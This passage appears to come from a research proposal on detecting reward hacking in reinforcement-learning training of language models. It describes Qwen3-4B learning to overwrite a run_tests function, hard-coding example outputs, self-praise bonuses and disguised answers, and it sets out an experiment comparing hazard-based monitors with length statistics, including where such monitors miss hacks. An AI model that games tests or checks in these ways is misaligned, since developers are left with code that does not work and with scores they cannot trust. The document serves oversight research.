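| SimHack | Replace the tests or hard-code examples | Varies by recipe and seed | None described |
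| Disguised answers | Copy the "problem number" | When reward overtakes a clean run's | Yes |

In the first testbed, Qwen3-4B solves programming problems, and a function called run_tests checks its code. The prompt mentions this function but doesn't show it. If the model writes its own version, that version replaces the real one. Before training, the model replaces the function, or tries to, in 0.09% of responses. It discovers the loophole after about 80 to 100 steps of GRPO, and after 200 steps it hacks in about 79% of responses to held-out problems. Models trained on the same problems without the loophole stay at about 0%.

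In CHERRL, Wang and colleagues (a different team from the one behind TRACE) gave Qwen3-4B a bonus for features such as self-praise. They dated each onset of reward hacking with 12 different pairs of thresholds, chose the most frequent result and reported the full range. The range for self-praise in instruction following is narrow, from step 478 to 492, but the range for the layout shortcut runs from step 301 to 443, so a detector's 50-step error would matter much less there. A good detector should raise no alarm in the two runs where the model never learned to exploit the bonus.

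They also built an agent that searches a training log for the onset, using the prompts, responses and scores but not the bonus. Its best version found all six onsets with an average error of 20 steps, while monitors that judged individual responses missed three. This is a strong baseline, but it relies on comparing early responses with late ones, which isn't possible for a monitor that has to raise an alarm during training.

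Deng and colleagues recorded the responses at every step of 325 runs for SimHack, about 19.3 million responses. They ran each of their main recipes with ten different random seeds. They define onset as the first step at which at least half of the responses are hacks. Some runs use the overwritten-tests loophole, and in others the model can hard-code the outputs of example tests shown in the prompt. The researchers plan to release the data, which would let others estimate hazards by counting endings, without training any models.

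However, hazards from consecutive steps of these runs wouldn't be comparable, because a typical step uses only 16 of the 992 problems in the overwritten-tests set, and some recipes put easy problems first. It would be better to compare responses to the same problem from different passes, each of which takes 62 steps.

SimHack is a simulator that predicts, before training starts, when reward hacking will begin. After learning from ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, it predicted the median onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight new recipes with an average error of 11%. Estimating the median from five real runs of each recipe gave an error of 24%. The simulator needs examples of known hacks, so it can't find an unexpected shortcut. It could still help researchers decide when to save checkpoints most often.

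### What hazards should show in each testbed

Researchers should write down the expected changes before looking at the results. With overwritten tests, a hacking response contains an extra function, so it should end later unless the model also shortens its solution. Hard-coded examples should make responses end sooner, though the prompts in that testbed already ask for minimal code. In CHERRL, the hazard should hardly change when the model learns to use particular words, so an alarm there would suggest the monitor was responding to something else.

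The overwritten tests also show a limitation of monitoring only the end token. The prompt asks for the code in a marked block, so the model must add any test function of its own before closing the block, where the end token is already very unlikely. After closing the block, the model probably stops reliably both before and after training. A fixed-prefix comparison could therefore find no change in the end token's probability, even though the model has learned to hack. Researchers should also record the probability of the marker that closes the block.

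The runs with disguised answers would be the most informative test because mean reasoning length, the simplest measure, has already failed to reveal the shortcut there. If hazards reveal it, they provide information that mean length does not.

### A possible experiment

The overwritten tests are a good place to start because each run takes about three hours on four GPUs. Researchers could train 20 models with the loophole and 39 without it, each with a different random seed. Training would take around 700 GPU-hours, and sampling responses for the tests would take additional compute. Researchers would use 19 of the runs without the loophole to set the alarm thresholds for an expected false-alarm rate of 5%, and the other 20 to check that rate.

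The clean runs should use the same problems and settings, with only the loophole closed. An experiment by the research group EleutherAI shows why. The group fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating at programming problems, then tried to predict from early checkpoints which kinds of cheating it would learn. One method separated the cases perfectly, but most of the negative cases came from models trained on different material. The method therefore mainly had to tell training sets apart, which the group worries was too easy.

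Every ten steps, each model would write ten responses to each of the same 200 held-out problems. The loophole should be available in every prompt, including those for the clean models, so that a difference in the prompts can't cause a difference in the hazard. Training in this testbed limited responses to 1,536 tokens, so the limit here should be higher, such as 4,096. Running the code from each response against the real tests would give the share of hacked responses at each checkpoint.

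The researchers would give the same responses to every detector:

- the termination hazard, from both counted endings and end-token probabilities
- mean length, several quantiles and the truncation rate
- the Wasserstein distance from the starting model's lengths

Each detector would get its own threshold from the same 19 clean runs, so that none would seem better just because it raised alarms more readily. The researchers could choose the bins using a few extra runs, then keep them fixed. They could also usefully compare the detectors with an agent that reads the responses available so far. TRACE doesn't suit this testbed, where the model writes code without a separate reasoning phase, but the researchers could add it when they repeat the experiment with disguised answers.

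### Scoring the detectors

The main measure should be lead time, the number of steps between the alarm and the point where half of the responses hack the reward. If hacking reaches half of the responses at step 90 and the alarm comes at step 70, the lead time is 20 steps. A run counts as a miss if no alarm comes before that point. The scores for CHERRL measure only the distance between predicted and actual onset, so an alarm 20 steps early scores the same as one 20 steps late. The early alarm is much more useful to a developer who wants to stop a run in time.

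A detector that raises alarms at random could seem to have an excellent lead time if one alarm happened to come early, such as at step 10. Alarms raised before any hacking appears should therefore count as warnings only if they are more common in the hacking runs than in the clean runs at the same steps.

EleutherAI's results give some reason to doubt that the hazard will change this early. At one early checkpoint, the reasoning before 35 of 56 successful exploits contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass". The first hacks looked accidental, and deliberate ones became common only later. If accidental hacks end at about the same points as honest responses, the hazard might not change until the model has learned to exploit the loophole deliberately. This experiment used supervised fine-tuning, and the results may differ under reinforcement learning.

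With twenty hacking runs, researchers could detect only a large difference between detectors. Suppose the hazard catches five runs that mean length misses, and mean length catches one that the hazard misses. If the two detectors were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 22% of the time. A split of eight to one would occur only about 4% of the time. SimHack's larger collection could help distinguish detectors that perform more similarly, once researchers have separate clean runs for measuring false alarms.

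### What would count against the method

Hazard monitoring would fail most clearly if, at the same false-alarm rate, it detected no more reward-hacking runs than the best simple length statistic, and detected them no earlier. Developers could then use the simpler statistic to decide when to investigate. This result would be less damaging if it occurred only with the overwritten tests, because mean length should change there too. If it also occurred with the disguised answers, there would be little reason to use hazards as an alarm.

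Hazards could still help developers choose which responses to read. They seem best suited to this use, so the experiment should test it separately. After each alarm, reviewers would read 20 responses chosen by where the hazard has changed, 20 chosen at random and 20 of the longest or shortest, without knowing which were which. The hazard would fail this test unless reviewers found more hacked responses in the first group than in each of the other two.
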